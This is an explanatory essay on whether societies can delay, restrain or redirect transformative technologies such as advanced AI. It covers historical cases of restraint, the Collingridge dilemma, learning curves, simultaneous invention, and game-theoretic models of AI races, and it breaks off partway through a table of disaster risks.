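# Whether societies can slow or redirect transformative technologies

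## What does it mean to slow or redirect a technology?

Slowing a technology means acting so that it arrives, or comes into wide use, later than it otherwise would. Redirecting one means changing which version of it people develop, or which of several technologies comes first. Both matter most for transformative technologies, those that could change economic or political life as deeply as industrialisation did. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the most discussed candidate today, and many people who discuss it treat its arrival as certain.

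This attitude rests on technological determinism, the view that technology develops along its own course and shapes society more than society shapes it. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) reports that nearly every influential American who speaks about AI, including computer scientists, presents it as a force acting on society from outside, while academic specialists mostly hold that social choices shape technology. The two groups disagree partly about the evidence and partly because "nobody can stop it" can mean several different things.

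### Where a society can act, and what it can do

A technology passes through roughly four stages: research, development, deployment and spread through the wider economy. A society can step in at any of them. During research, scientists find out whether something is possible. The legal scholar Edward Parson recounts in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that biologists halted experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) in the early 1970s while experts assessed the danger. Development turns knowledge into a working product. The physicist Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton nuclear weapon, but it was never built, according to the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Deployment puts the product to use, and Maas credits treaties with ending the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era at that stage.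 Rules can still work after a technology has spread. Parson notes that industrial countries began to clean up cars only after putting millions of dirty ones on the road. The stages overlap, especially in software, where a company can sell a product while still researching it.

Restraint is a decision not to develop, or not to deploy, a technology that someone could pursue. Maas reserves the word for decisions meant to last indefinitely, but a broader sense is more convenient because the people who make such a decision often do not know how long it will last. Delay is restraint that postpones a technology without preventing it. The pause in recombinant DNA research was a delay, because the research resumed under tighter laboratory rules. It was also a moratorium, which is an agreed halt that lasts for a fixed time or until the parties meet stated conditions. Abandonment means giving up a technology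 altogether, as the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did with "death dust", a weapon that would have scattered radioactive material.

A society can also limit a technology by ruling out certain uses while allowing others. One current proposal would keep military AI out of nuclear command and control. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) reports growing support for the idea, and adds that anyone who draws such a red line must first specify the harm it is meant to prevent. Finally, a society can redirect a technology by moving effort from one line of development to another. In the early 1990s DARPA, the US military's research agency, ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" and moved the money to applied computing, such as models of nuclear explosions. Differential technological development is redirection on a larger scale. It means speeding up protective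 technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, so that the protective ones arrive first.

### Restraint and its lookalikes

Most ideas for machines are never built, usually without anyone forbidding them. The inventor fails, the device works but costs too much, or nobody wants it yet. *Two Kinds of Technology Change* gives examples of ideas that came before there was a market for them. Charles Babbage and Ada Lovelace had the key ideas of the modern computer many decades before the 1890 US census supplied a customer willing to pay for one. The telegraph and the submarine also existed as ideas long before prices made them marketable. These delays are not evidence that a society can hold back a technology it wants.

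The cases are hard to tell apart. Electric cars held an equal share of the American market in the 1900s, and Maas attributes their decline to taste, as buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. But the batteries of the time also stored far less energy than a tank of petrol, and if that was the main cause, the electric car counts as a technical shortfall. Even on Maas's account, the decline came from many separate purchases rather than a single decision. English sawmills are a stranger case, because investors avoided mechanised mills for centuries in the mistaken belief that Parliament had outlawed them.

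Maas argues that people who look back on this history tend to undercount restraint, because unbuilt weapons get little attention and later observers assume that an abandoned project could never have worked. That is plausible, but a search for examples of restraint will also include projects that ended for mundane reasons. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint and abandonment after development, and says many need much further analysis. In *Paths Untaken*, the apparent reasons for stopping include cost, doubts about feasibility, overlap with other technologies, institutional infighting and diplomatic haggling. Concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure seems to have been decisive in only a few cases.

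The length of the list is therefore a poor guide to how often societies have turned down a technology they could have had. A convincing case needs evidence from the period showing that the people in charge expected the technology to work, thought it worth having, and stopped anyway. Cases of infighting fit this test awkwardly because infighting can lead to a deliberate decision to stop, but not one based on the technology's dangers, so they offer little guidance to anyone who wants to stop a technology because it is dangerous.

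### Eventually, soon, and for one use

Someone who calls a technology inevitable may mean that somebody will invent it eventually, that somebody will invent it soon, or that people will use it in a particular way. The first claim can be true even if the other two are false.

The flying shuttle, which carries thread across a loom much faster than a hand can pass it, appeared in 1733, after people had been weaving for about five thousand years. An ancient weaver who expected it soon would have been right that someone would invent it but wrong by millennia about when.

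The uses of a technology are not fixed in advance either. Once physicists understood nuclear fission, no government could erase that knowledge. It made both reactors and bombs possible, but it did not determine which of them a country would build. Several states built bombs, but Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. Some of those states now run reactors for electricity.

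The claim that humanity will eventually build every useful machine rules out only permanent abandonment. Delay requires that the date can move, and redirection requires that the technology's use, or the order in which technologies arrive, can still change. A person can therefore accept the claim and still favour a thirty-year delay, provided something worthwhile, such as a protective technology, would arrive in the meantime. The claim is also almost impossible to test, since a technology that nobody has built may yet appear next century.

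The flying shuttle's late arrival shows that need alone does not determine when an invention appears. But nobody arranged that delay, and deliberately changing when an invention appears may still be very hard.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Even if a society can change both when a technology arrives and how it is used, it must still decide when to intervene. The British scholar David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that there is no good moment. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes him as writing, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time the need is clear, change has become expensive and slow.

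Collingridge's own example was the car, as Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908, changing how people designed and used cars would have been easy, but nobody could have predicted leaded petrol or city smog. Today the harms are well known, but changing the system is a huge undertaking. One reason is that technologies depend on each other, so a different fuel requires different engines, refineries and filling stations. Parson also stresses a political reason, which is that groups with an interest in the technology's survival gather around it and resist control.

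Because early prediction fails, Collingridge advised making decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo its effects at little expense. Collingridge called this property corrigibility. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list further remedies that later writers have neglected, including keeping several options open, building systems that perform well despite errors, and managing entrenchment early. For instance, a system of many small units is easier to change than one made of a few very large units.

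Croy finds a flaw in this. Corrigibility costs money, and a developer cannot decide how much to spend on it without estimating how often mistakes will occur and how severe they will be. That estimate requires the same foresight that Collingridge had declared impossible. Croy responds by treating prediction as a matter of degree. For example, people in 1990 could forecast the effects of the electric car far better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the car.

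Parson's review of forty years of regulation gives this repair some support. New technologies often do damage through familiar mechanisms, such as pollution from burning fuel, which regulators can foresee. In other fields, knowledge is poor but control is strong. For example, a few competent organisations run nuclear power stations, which have several layers of safety equipment, and almost nobody opposes strict rules for them in principle. Scientific research is another such field, because much of it depends on public money and researchers form small, closely connected communities. Parson concedes that a good record of avoiding very rare disasters may be partly luck.

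The dilemma is worst when knowledge and control are both weak. That tends to happen when the mechanism of harm is newly discovered, when the harm depends on how people respond to the technology, or when one name covers many different capabilities. Parson gives AI as an example of the last case and warns that rules aimed at a label can cover too much or too little. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals (2026)* places generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images) on the late side of the dilemma already, with many risks becoming apparent only after wide deployment.

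*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two responses. Regulators can keep rules flexible enough to change as evidence comes in, or researchers can study early the different futures a technology might bring. Parson would go further in some cases and restrict research itself. Gene-editing kits were already on sale for about $200 when Parson was writing, and once thousands of hobbyists own a dangerous capability, regulators can do little to control it. Acting that early would restrict some things that would have turned out harmless, so Parson wants such controls to be easy to loosen as well as to tighten.

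### Learning curves and lock-in

Part of the growing cost of changing course follows a simple formula. The learning curve is the regular fall in a technology's unit cost each time its total output doubles:

C(x) = C₀(x/x₀)^(−b)

Here x is the total number of units ever made, C(x) is the cost of a unit at that point, C₀ is the cost when the total was x₀, and b sets how fast the cost declines. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, the share of the cost that disappears with each doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b). In *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization*, Ouassou, Straus and colleagues (2021) trace the idea to the engineer Theodore Wright, who observed that the labour needed to build one more aircraft fell by 20% whenever the total number built doubled.

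For solar panels, for example, ITRPV's *International Technology Roadmap for Photovoltaics* (2026) calculates a learning rate of 26% for 1976 to 2025, which makes b about 0.43. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had shipped a total of 3,178 gigawatts of panels, and the price was $0.09 per watt. When the total doubles to 6,356 gigawatts, the formula gives a price of 0.09 × 2^(−0.43), or about $0.067 per watt.

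In this formula, the price falls with each doubling of total output, however long the doubling takes. At the 2025 pace of 706 gigawatts a year, the next doubling takes four and a half years, and at half that pace it takes nine. A society that slowed deployment would therefore also slow improvement. The same arithmetic can produce lock-in, where an early choice has become too costly to reverse, even if another would have been better. If two designs start at the same cost and both follow Wright's 20% rate, but one gets ten doublings of output and the other gets none, the first ends up at about 11% of the other's cost. Buyers will then prefer it even if the neglected design had more promise.

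The formula has limits. TaiyangNews' *ITRPV Sees PV Shipments Stabilize At 706 GW In 2025* gives a solar learning rate of 40.8% for 2006 to 2025 alone, which would put the price after the next doubling nearer $0.053. Most technologies show no such steady decline. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* gives bicycles, fridges and coal power plants as examples. Ouassou and colleagues add that the curve applies only once a technology is on the market, and that costs may rise before then.

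It is also unclear how much of the fall in costs comes from production. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that when output grows smoothly, forecasts based on output and forecasts based on time alone are similar. The Second World War allows a better test because the war, rather than falling prices, created the demand for weapons. In *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) found that production experience and outside technical progress contributed roughly equally to the wartime fall in costs. If that holds more widely, cutting production would slow a technology's improvement by less than the formula implies.

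### Routes to transformative capability

Redirection can also mean choosing between whole technologies that might lead to similar powers, such as AI, cognitive enhancement and whole brain emulation. AI research aims to build transformative capability in computer systems, perhaps as far as superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every intellectual task. Cognitive enhancement would raise human intellectual ability by genetic, medical or technical means. The genetic methods are still new. In 2025, according to *The Science Fiction Science Method*, fertility clinics were only beginning to let parents choose or reject specific traits in their offspring. Whole brain emulation would use a computer to run a model of a particular brain that is detailed enough to reproduce how that brain works.

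## Is the course of invention fixed?

Choosing among such routes makes sense only if people can influence which technologies appear and when. The best-known evidence that they cannot is how often inventors working separately produce the same thing. On 14 February 1876, for instance, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both took telephone designs to the US patent office. If Bell had given up the year before, someone else would almost certainly have invented the telephone.

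### Counting simultaneous inventions

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, which lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently. They drew the list from histories of science and practical invention, so it mostly covers the last few centuries. They left out cases such as the circulation of the blood, where the rival contributions differed too much. Ogburn explained the pattern by arguing that inventions combine things that already exist, so once a society has boats and steam engines, someone will very probably put an engine in a boat.

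Not every discovery on the list was simultaneous, and the laws of heredity are one exception. Gregor Mendel worked them out by 1865, and three other botanists were able to find them again, but not until thirty-five years later, in 1900.

By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had extended the collection to more than 260 cases. In a passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he went further and proposed that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", even those that seem to have had a single discoverer. One reason a multiple can look like a single discovery is that scientists who learn that a rival has finished first usually drop the project, and their unfinished work never enters the record. That surely happens, but it also makes the hypothesis very hard to refute, because a defender can always say that a lone discoverer had rivals who gave up.

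Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, notes that such lists prove only that independent discovery is possible. Estimating how common it is requires a set of inventions chosen for other reasons. Brian Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, used about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970, taken from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions. For each one, Potter looked for other people who had described a mechanism that could plausibly have worked, made a serious attempt on a sound principle, or succeeded or nearly succeeded. Potter found such parallel efforts for 105 of the inventions (55%), and for 72 (38%) more than one inventor succeeded or came close. These shares varied little across decades or across fields such as chemistry and electrical engineering.

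Potter warns that independence is hard to establish and that many classifications were judgement calls. Still, Potter's count of simultaneous inventions is lower than some accounts suggest. The patent scholar Lemley writes in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that in surveys of hundreds of significant technologies, almost all were invented simultaneously or nearly so. In Potter's sample, 85 inventions had no known rival of any kind.

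Simultaneous discovery is far less common in ordinary research. Clancy estimates from several studies that there is a roughly 2 to 3% chance that a second team is about to publish the same finding. The figure is 2.9% in structural biology, where the record is unusually complete because researchers deposit nearly every protein structure in a shared database. The rate is lower still for US patents, where formal disputes over who invented something first affected about 0.02% of applications.

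Clancy then estimates how long a discovery would stay missing if its discoverer gave up. If somebody else has a chance p of making it in any given year, the chance that it is still missing after twenty years is

(1 − p)^20

The chance of a twenty-year gap is 67% if p is 2%, and 54% if p is 3%. But important problems attract more people. If p is 10% for an important idea, Clancy's illustrative figure, the chance falls to 12%. This would explain why Potter, who looked only at famous inventions, found so many multiples. It also suggests that the main lines of science and technology have plenty of redundancy, while the details have very little.

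In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) reach a similar result on a much larger scale. They searched more than 40 million articles for papers that had independently displaced the same older work in later citations. Breakthroughs typically appeared as multiples, and a few had far more claimants than a simple lottery model of discovery would predict. However, two papers can displace the same reference without containing the same idea, so this method may count some false multiples.

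### Convergence between isolated societies

Bell and Gray lived in the same country and worked with the same science and materials, so their coincidence is weak evidence of what a different society would have invented. In *What Technology Wants*, Kevin Kelly (2010) therefore turns to prehistory, when people on different continents had almost no contact. The archaeologist John Troeng had catalogued 53 innovations, not counting farming, that arose separately in Africa, in western Eurasia, and in east Asia and Australia. People in the Americas also made 22 of them. With a statistician's help, Kelly compared the order in which the innovations appeared and found a correlation of 0.93 for the first three regions and 0.85 with the Americas included, where 1 would mean an identical order.

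Part of that agreement is unavoidable, since nobody can weave cloth before making thread. But rock art also came before sewing in all three regions, and pottery before metalwork, for no obvious reason. The list includes only the 53 innovations that all three regions made, so the correlation measures how closely the regions agreed on the order of those inventions. It would be just as high if each region had also missed a hundred inventions that the others made.

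Kelly also claims only that the general idea of an invention is inevitable, not its form or use. During the Second World War, six teams working in secret from one another derived the same formula for a nuclear chain reaction. Four treated it as mere theory. Two used it in their experiments, and one of those made a bomb. Kelly thinks somebody was bound to find the formula at that time, but that what each country did with it was not settled in advance.

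### The completion conjecture

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom states the technological completion conjecture, which is that humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological development does not effectively cease.

The conjecture is about capabilities, so it can come true even if people never build a particular machine, provided another machine does the same job. It applies only if research continues, so it predicts nothing in the event of human extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation or a lasting worldwide end to research. If research stopped in one field but continued elsewhere, the conjecture implies that the halt would eventually end. Bostrom has acknowledged that this could be wrong, either because a capability is too hard to reach or because people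 never develop it. In the same book he argues for differential technological development, since the conjecture leaves open when technologies will arrive and in what order.

### The Mechanize essay

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and manner, whatever anyone decides now. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there.

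They first argue that technologies form a tree of dependencies that people discover rather than design. Nobody could build a telescope before lens grinding or an electric light before electricity. They then argue that an invention follows soon after its prerequisites, citing technologies that several people invented at about the same time, such as the telephone, the jet engine and the modern process for smelting aluminium. They also use the chip maker Nvidia's revenue to infer that enough compute (the processing power used to train or run AI systems) to train OpenAI's language model GPT-4 first existed around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it.

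When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had been isolated from the Old World for more than ten thousand years, yet they had irrigation, street grids, currency and tax collectors. From such cases, Barnett and colleagues conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

One objection is that societies have held some technologies back, and the essay answers two examples. It argues that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric dams could do the same work for nearly the same price. A fair test needs a technology that offers something nothing else can, such as nuclear weapons, which many states built and kept despite international efforts to stop their spread. Barnett and colleagues say of the seemingly stronger example, human cloning, that it would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage and has been feasible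 for only about one generation. They accept that societies can delay or regulate a technology, but they argue that societies won't give one up if it offers quick and overwhelming gains, because their rivals won't.

The last step applies this to AI. A person with a vacuum cleaner can clean only one room at a time, whereas a factory can make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. Barnett and colleagues think the same holds for almost every job, so AI that replaces workers will eventually outcompete AI that assists them. They also make a separate claim, with much less argument, that full automation would be good, mainly because of the wealth and medical progress it could bring.

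The essay starts with technology in general, but its conclusion covers only technologies that give their owners a large and rapid advantage. In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, who has a stake in the matter as co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, notices this shift and calls the result unfalsifiable, since a determinist can always say that any technology people did without must not have been decisive. The criticism is fair if people judge the advantage only afterwards. If they judged it beforehand, the narrower claim could be tested, and it would be interesting. Instead, the essay exempts nuclear power because substitutes existed and cloning because the benefits come slowly, when both outcomes were already known.

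Some of its other examples are about the spread of technologies that already existed. Britain failed to stop the export of its industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and the United States failed to contain strong encryption in the 1990s. In both cases, other people only had to copy the technology. These failures show how hard it is to stop a technology from spreading, but they are weaker evidence that somebody must invent it.

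### What the lists leave out

Every list of simultaneous inventions includes only inventions that somebody made. If people between 1800 and 1970 had missed another 190 important inventions that were within their reach, Potter's figure would still be 55%. Researchers can learn how much a society misses only by comparing it with another society that made the inventions it missed.

The wheel offers such a comparison. Barnett and colleagues list it among the inventions that distant civilisations made independently. Drago replies that nobody in Mesoamerica used carts, although people there knew the principle and made wheeled toys. The Maya even built paved roads, one of them over sixty miles long. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable draught animals. Drago answers that handcarts and wheelbarrows need none, and that the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals. If carts would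 have been worth having, a society passed over a useful technology for centuries; if not, people were responding sensibly to local conditions, which is close to what a determinist would expect. Drago's other examples avoid this difficulty. For instance, Greeks of the second century BC built a geared device for tracking the heavens, and nobody made anything of similar complexity until at least the fourteenth century AD.

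More recent evidence comes from wars that divided scientists. Clancy reports that after the First World War broke out, scientists cited papers from the enemy side 85% less than before. The two sides' research topics also drifted further apart in each year of the war. If the next discovery had been equally obvious to everyone, the two groups should have kept working on similar topics. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole areas that their American colleagues had barely entered. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for twenty years and asked everyone in America who might know the answer before he learned that Soviet researchers had done a great deal of work on such problems. Clancy cautions that the most important results may still have crossed the border or been found on both sides.

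So Gray's ability to replace Bell does not show that another society would have replaced theirs, and it is little evidence of what happens when a decision affects every inventor at once. Merton recognized this difficulty in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), where he wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody had properly identified. One of them is the number of people working on the problem. If funders keep reducing that number, a discovery may become "anything but inevitable", at least for a time. In Clancy's formula, a policy that cut the yearly chance of discovery from 10% to 3% would raise the chance of a twenty-year gap from 12% to 54%. Merton was arguing against cuts to supposedly wasteful duplicate research, but the same reasoning applies to deliberate attempts to delay a discovery.

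### How one version wins

Even when some technology of a given kind is bound to appear, several versions may compete. The economist Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how chance can decide between them when each new user makes a technology more attractive, for example because engineers learn from experience.

Suppose there are two technologies, A and B, and two equally common kinds of buyer who arrive in random order. The first kind gets a benefit of 10 from A and 8 from B. The second gets 8 from A and 12 from B. Each purchase of a technology adds 0.1 to its benefit for every later buyer. Initially, the first kind buys A and the second buys B. But once A is more than 40 buyers ahead, its lead is worth more than the 4 points by which the second kind prefers B, so everyone buys A from then on. Similarly, everyone buys B once it is more than 20 ahead. The difference between the two totals moves up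 or down by one at random until A leads by 41 or B leads by 21, which must eventually happen. The chance that A wins is 21/(21 + 41), or about 34%.

These invented numbers illustrate what Arthur meant by lock-in. B is better for the average buyer, but the market settles permanently on A about a third of the time. This happens without anyone making a mistake, and nobody could predict the winner from the two technologies alone. Without the 0.1 bonus, each kind of buyer would stay with its favourite and there would be no lock-in.

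The model leaves out anyone with the money and foresight to intervene. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that if the neglected technology is much better, somebody can profit by subsidising the switch, so costly lock-in should be rare. Whether anyone does so depends largely on how much better the technology is and whether they can see this in time.

Robin Cowan applied Arthur's theory to nuclear reactors in 1990. Most of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water both to cool the core and to slow the neutrons that sustain the reaction. According to Cowan, many experts considered the design inferior to its rivals, which used gas or heavy water. But the US Navy had chosen light water for submarines, where a compact reactor mattered most, and had paid for years of development. This put light water well ahead when a civilian market emerged,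 and it was entrenched by the time the other designs were ready. It is uncertain how good those designs would have become with the same investment, so there is a stronger case that light water won by an accident of timing than that it was the wrong choice. The lock-in was also incomplete, since Canada kept building heavy-water reactors.

Something similar may have happened in AI. In 2020 Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Researchers had most of the basic ideas behind today's neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numerical connections) by the end of the 1980s, but the ordinary processors of the time were badly suited to running them. Neural networks became widely used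 in the 2010s, when researchers ran them on graphics chips, which perform many simple calculations at once and were developed largely for video games. Hooker worries that other promising ideas are now being neglected in the same way, because chip makers design their products around neural networks.

This complicates the Mechanize example of GPT-4. OpenAI may have trained the model soon after enough compute became available, but when that happened depended partly on how much people had spent on video games. A determinist can fairly answer that some other demand for fast parallel chips would have arisen, though nobody knows how much later.

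### Does contingency wash out?

Determinists reply to all these cases that a delay of thirty years is hardly noticeable on a scale of centuries. Wheeled vehicles are now common in Mexico City, builders have concrete again, and neural networks eventually got the chips they needed.

Drago objects that this confuses spread with invention. Spaniards brought the cart to Mexico, which does not show that the people of Mesoamerica would have invented it. He also points to renewable energy, which governments subsidised for years when it could not compete with fossil fuels. The growing output helped bring the cost down. Cheap solar panels might have come eventually without subsidies, but the timing matters because carbon dioxide accumulates in the meantime. The example weakens the Mechanize argument less than Drago suggests, because Barnett and colleagues already allow that people can choose among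 energy sources. They deny that AI which assists workers is a substitute for AI which replaces them. Drago thinks it could be, at least for a long time, since people whose jobs are at risk would pay well for tools that keep them competitive. This disagreement is about the economics of AI, so the history of invention cannot settle it.

Some people who think the course of technology is fixed in the long run still argue that the route matters. In *Water Above the Ocean*, a self-described technodeterminist compares technological change to the end of the British Empire. The writer argues that the United States, Canada and India would all have become independent eventually, but Canada's independence came slowly and peacefully, while India's displaced millions of people and led to hundreds of thousands of deaths. The writer also argues that speeding up automation gives societies less time to prepare,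 and that those who speed it up are responsible for the added risk even if automation is coming anyway.

The long view is also weakest for the decision that matters most here, a decision by every country to hold back a technology. When one isolated society neglected a useful technology, another could eventually supply it, as Spain did in Mexico. If every country held back, no outsider would be left to supply the technology. A determinist has to argue that some country or company would always develop it anyway, and the evidence for that comes from how rivals behave rather than how inventors do.

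## Does competition between rivals rule restraint out?

The belief that some country or company would always go ahead rests on a theory about selection. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who leads frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, calls this theory military–economic adaptationism and explained it in a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

### How competition narrows choice

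Societies can differ for a time in how they live and which tools they use because of taste, religion or politics alone. But every society needs resources, and eventually it meets others that want the same ones. If one society adopts a tool that makes it richer or stronger, neighbours that ignore the tool fall behind, and eventually they must adopt it or lose trade, land or independence to those that did. After enough rounds, the surviving societies mostly use whatever helps in trade and war. Dafoe makes this point in reply to critics of determinism who say that technology merely opens a door, arguing that competition "forces us through".

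Governments rarely have to be defeated before competition changes what they do, because they foresee defeat and change course. This makes the pressure hard to see in any single decision. Dafoe thinks this is why researchers who study one invention closely tend to find human choice, while those who study whole centuries tend to find determinism.

Dafoe's main example is Japan, where the Tokugawa shoguns brought the country's gunsmiths together and paid them not to make guns, until the skill was lost. Some historians think more guns survived than this account suggests, but Japan certainly fell far behind Western armies. It could do so safely because the sea made it hard to invade. Then in 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steam warships, demonstrated their cannon, and promised to return with more ships. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new government began learning Western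 industry as fast as it could.

The theory has limits, most of which Dafoe accepts. It applies to long periods and large regions rather than to one government's next decision. It also applies only when a technology gives an advantage in trade or war and rivals are able and willing to use that advantage. Military competition has declined greatly in the modern era, though Dafoe notes that warnings about falling behind an adversary still influence politics in almost any country.

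The theory also doesn't predict how long this takes. Japan's policy lasted roughly two centuries, which would be a success for anyone seeking a thirty-year delay. It ended because outsiders had steamships, which nobody would have had if every country had held back.

### Rivalry and adoption since 1820

If the theory is right, countries should adopt new technology faster when they have more to fear from each other. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, tested this with records of twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They measured adoption as the yearly growth in units per person, and rivalry with an index of how unevenly six resources were divided among states: total population, urban population, military spending, military personnel, iron and steel output, and energy use. The index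 is 0 when all states are equal and 1 when one state has everything. They took a lower score to mean more rivalry, reasoning that evenly matched states are more likely to fight over a disagreement, whereas a weak state usually backs down before a strong one.

Adoption was faster when power was more evenly spread. A fall of one standard deviation in the index of power concentration, from 0.28 to 0.24, raised expected growth in technology use from 4.26% to 5.6% a year. By the same straight-line estimate, an equal rise would lower growth to about 2.9%, so weaker rivalry would slow adoption but not stop it.

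Although the sample has 82,567 observations, the index has only one value for each year, so Milner and Solstad also ran the test on 188 yearly averages. In that test, the index alone accounted for about 40% of the variation. Changes in the index helped to predict later changes in adoption, but not the other way round. Measuring power by steel and energy is somewhat circular, because both are partly products of technology, but the result held without them.

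Sweden shows how the pressure can work. Its parliament had refused to fund railways for more than 25 years when the Crimean War broke out in 1853. Nobody expected an immediate attack on Sweden, but parliament soon approved large public investments, and a future finance minister compared railways to fortifications. By the early 1870s, railway building took almost 15% of government revenue.

These findings concern the adoption of existing technologies. Milner and Solstad found no link between the concentration of power and the pace of invention for their twenty technologies. They also think their theory may fit cutting-edge technologies less well, such as the machines that make computer chips, because a few dominant states can cooperate to keep them from others. So the study is good evidence that rivalry spreads useful technologies, but not that it forces somebody to invent them.

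### Two games that look alike

The tools in that study helped the countries that adopted them. The incentives are different for a technology that might destroy everyone, including its builder. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can show how. *Let’s think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) starts with an ordinary arms race. Two rivals each choose whether to build weapons, which costs 1 unit. If only one builds, it takes everything the other owns, worth 10 units. In each cell below, A's result comes first and B's second.

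| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| **A builds** | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

A is better off building whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 9 by building instead of 0, and if B builds, A loses 1 instead of 10. The same is true for B, so both build and both lose 1, although both would have done better if neither had built. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back is worth little here without enforcement, because each side gains by breaking it even when it is sure the other will keep it.

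Now suppose that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which both sides lose everything. The average results become:

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **A builds** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

A now does best by building if B builds and holding back if B holds back. There are two Nash equilibria, which are combinations of choices where neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone. In one, both sides build, and in the other, neither does. This is a trust game, also called a stag hunt after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare. An agreement to hold back can now last without enforcement if each side believes the other will keep it.

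The two tables differ only in the chance of disaster. If that chance is p, building alone is worth 9 − 20p on average, which is better than holding back if p is below 45%. Against a rival who builds, building is worth −1 − 10p, which is better than the −10 from holding back if p is below 90%. With these invented stakes, the game is a prisoner's dilemma below 45% and a trust game between 45% and 90%. Above 90%, neither side should build, whatever the other does.

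If each side would lose 100 in the disaster instead of 10, the lower figure drops from 45% to about 8%, but the upper one stays at 90%. Once B is building, the disaster threatens A just as much whether A builds or not, so its size doesn't affect A's decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds the same result in a model of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Greater danger makes a joint halt more attractive, but it gives a state no extra reason to halt alone.

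People disagree about which game describes advanced AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats it as a prisoner's dilemma in which country i wants to maximise

U_i = m_i − ψm_j

where m_i is its own AI capability, m_j is its rival's, and ψ measures how much it minds the rival's. Since safety work slows capability growth, each country cuts safety to the minimum. But the formula has no term for a disaster. A country with these aims would neglect safety even if ψ were zero and it had no rival to worry about, so the formula cannot show that rivalry would make a country accept a danger it understood.

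Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust game. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. If so, Katzke and Futerman reply, a rival that sees itself losing has strong reasons to start a war first, and whoever wins the race may lose control of the system. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that the race could be a trust game or a prisoner’s dilemma, depending partly on what states believe about the costs and about how soon AGI will arrive.

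### Rivals, enmity and information

Rivals choose how carefully to build as well as whether to build. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams that each have a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest c − s builds AI first. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 after a disaster and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

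Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth se. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses s = μ/(en), or full safety if that exceeds 1. More teams and more enmity both mean less safety.

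The formulas for better-informed teams are longer. For μ = 2, where the largest possible gap in skill counts for twice as much as abandoning all precautions, they give these risks of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
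| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

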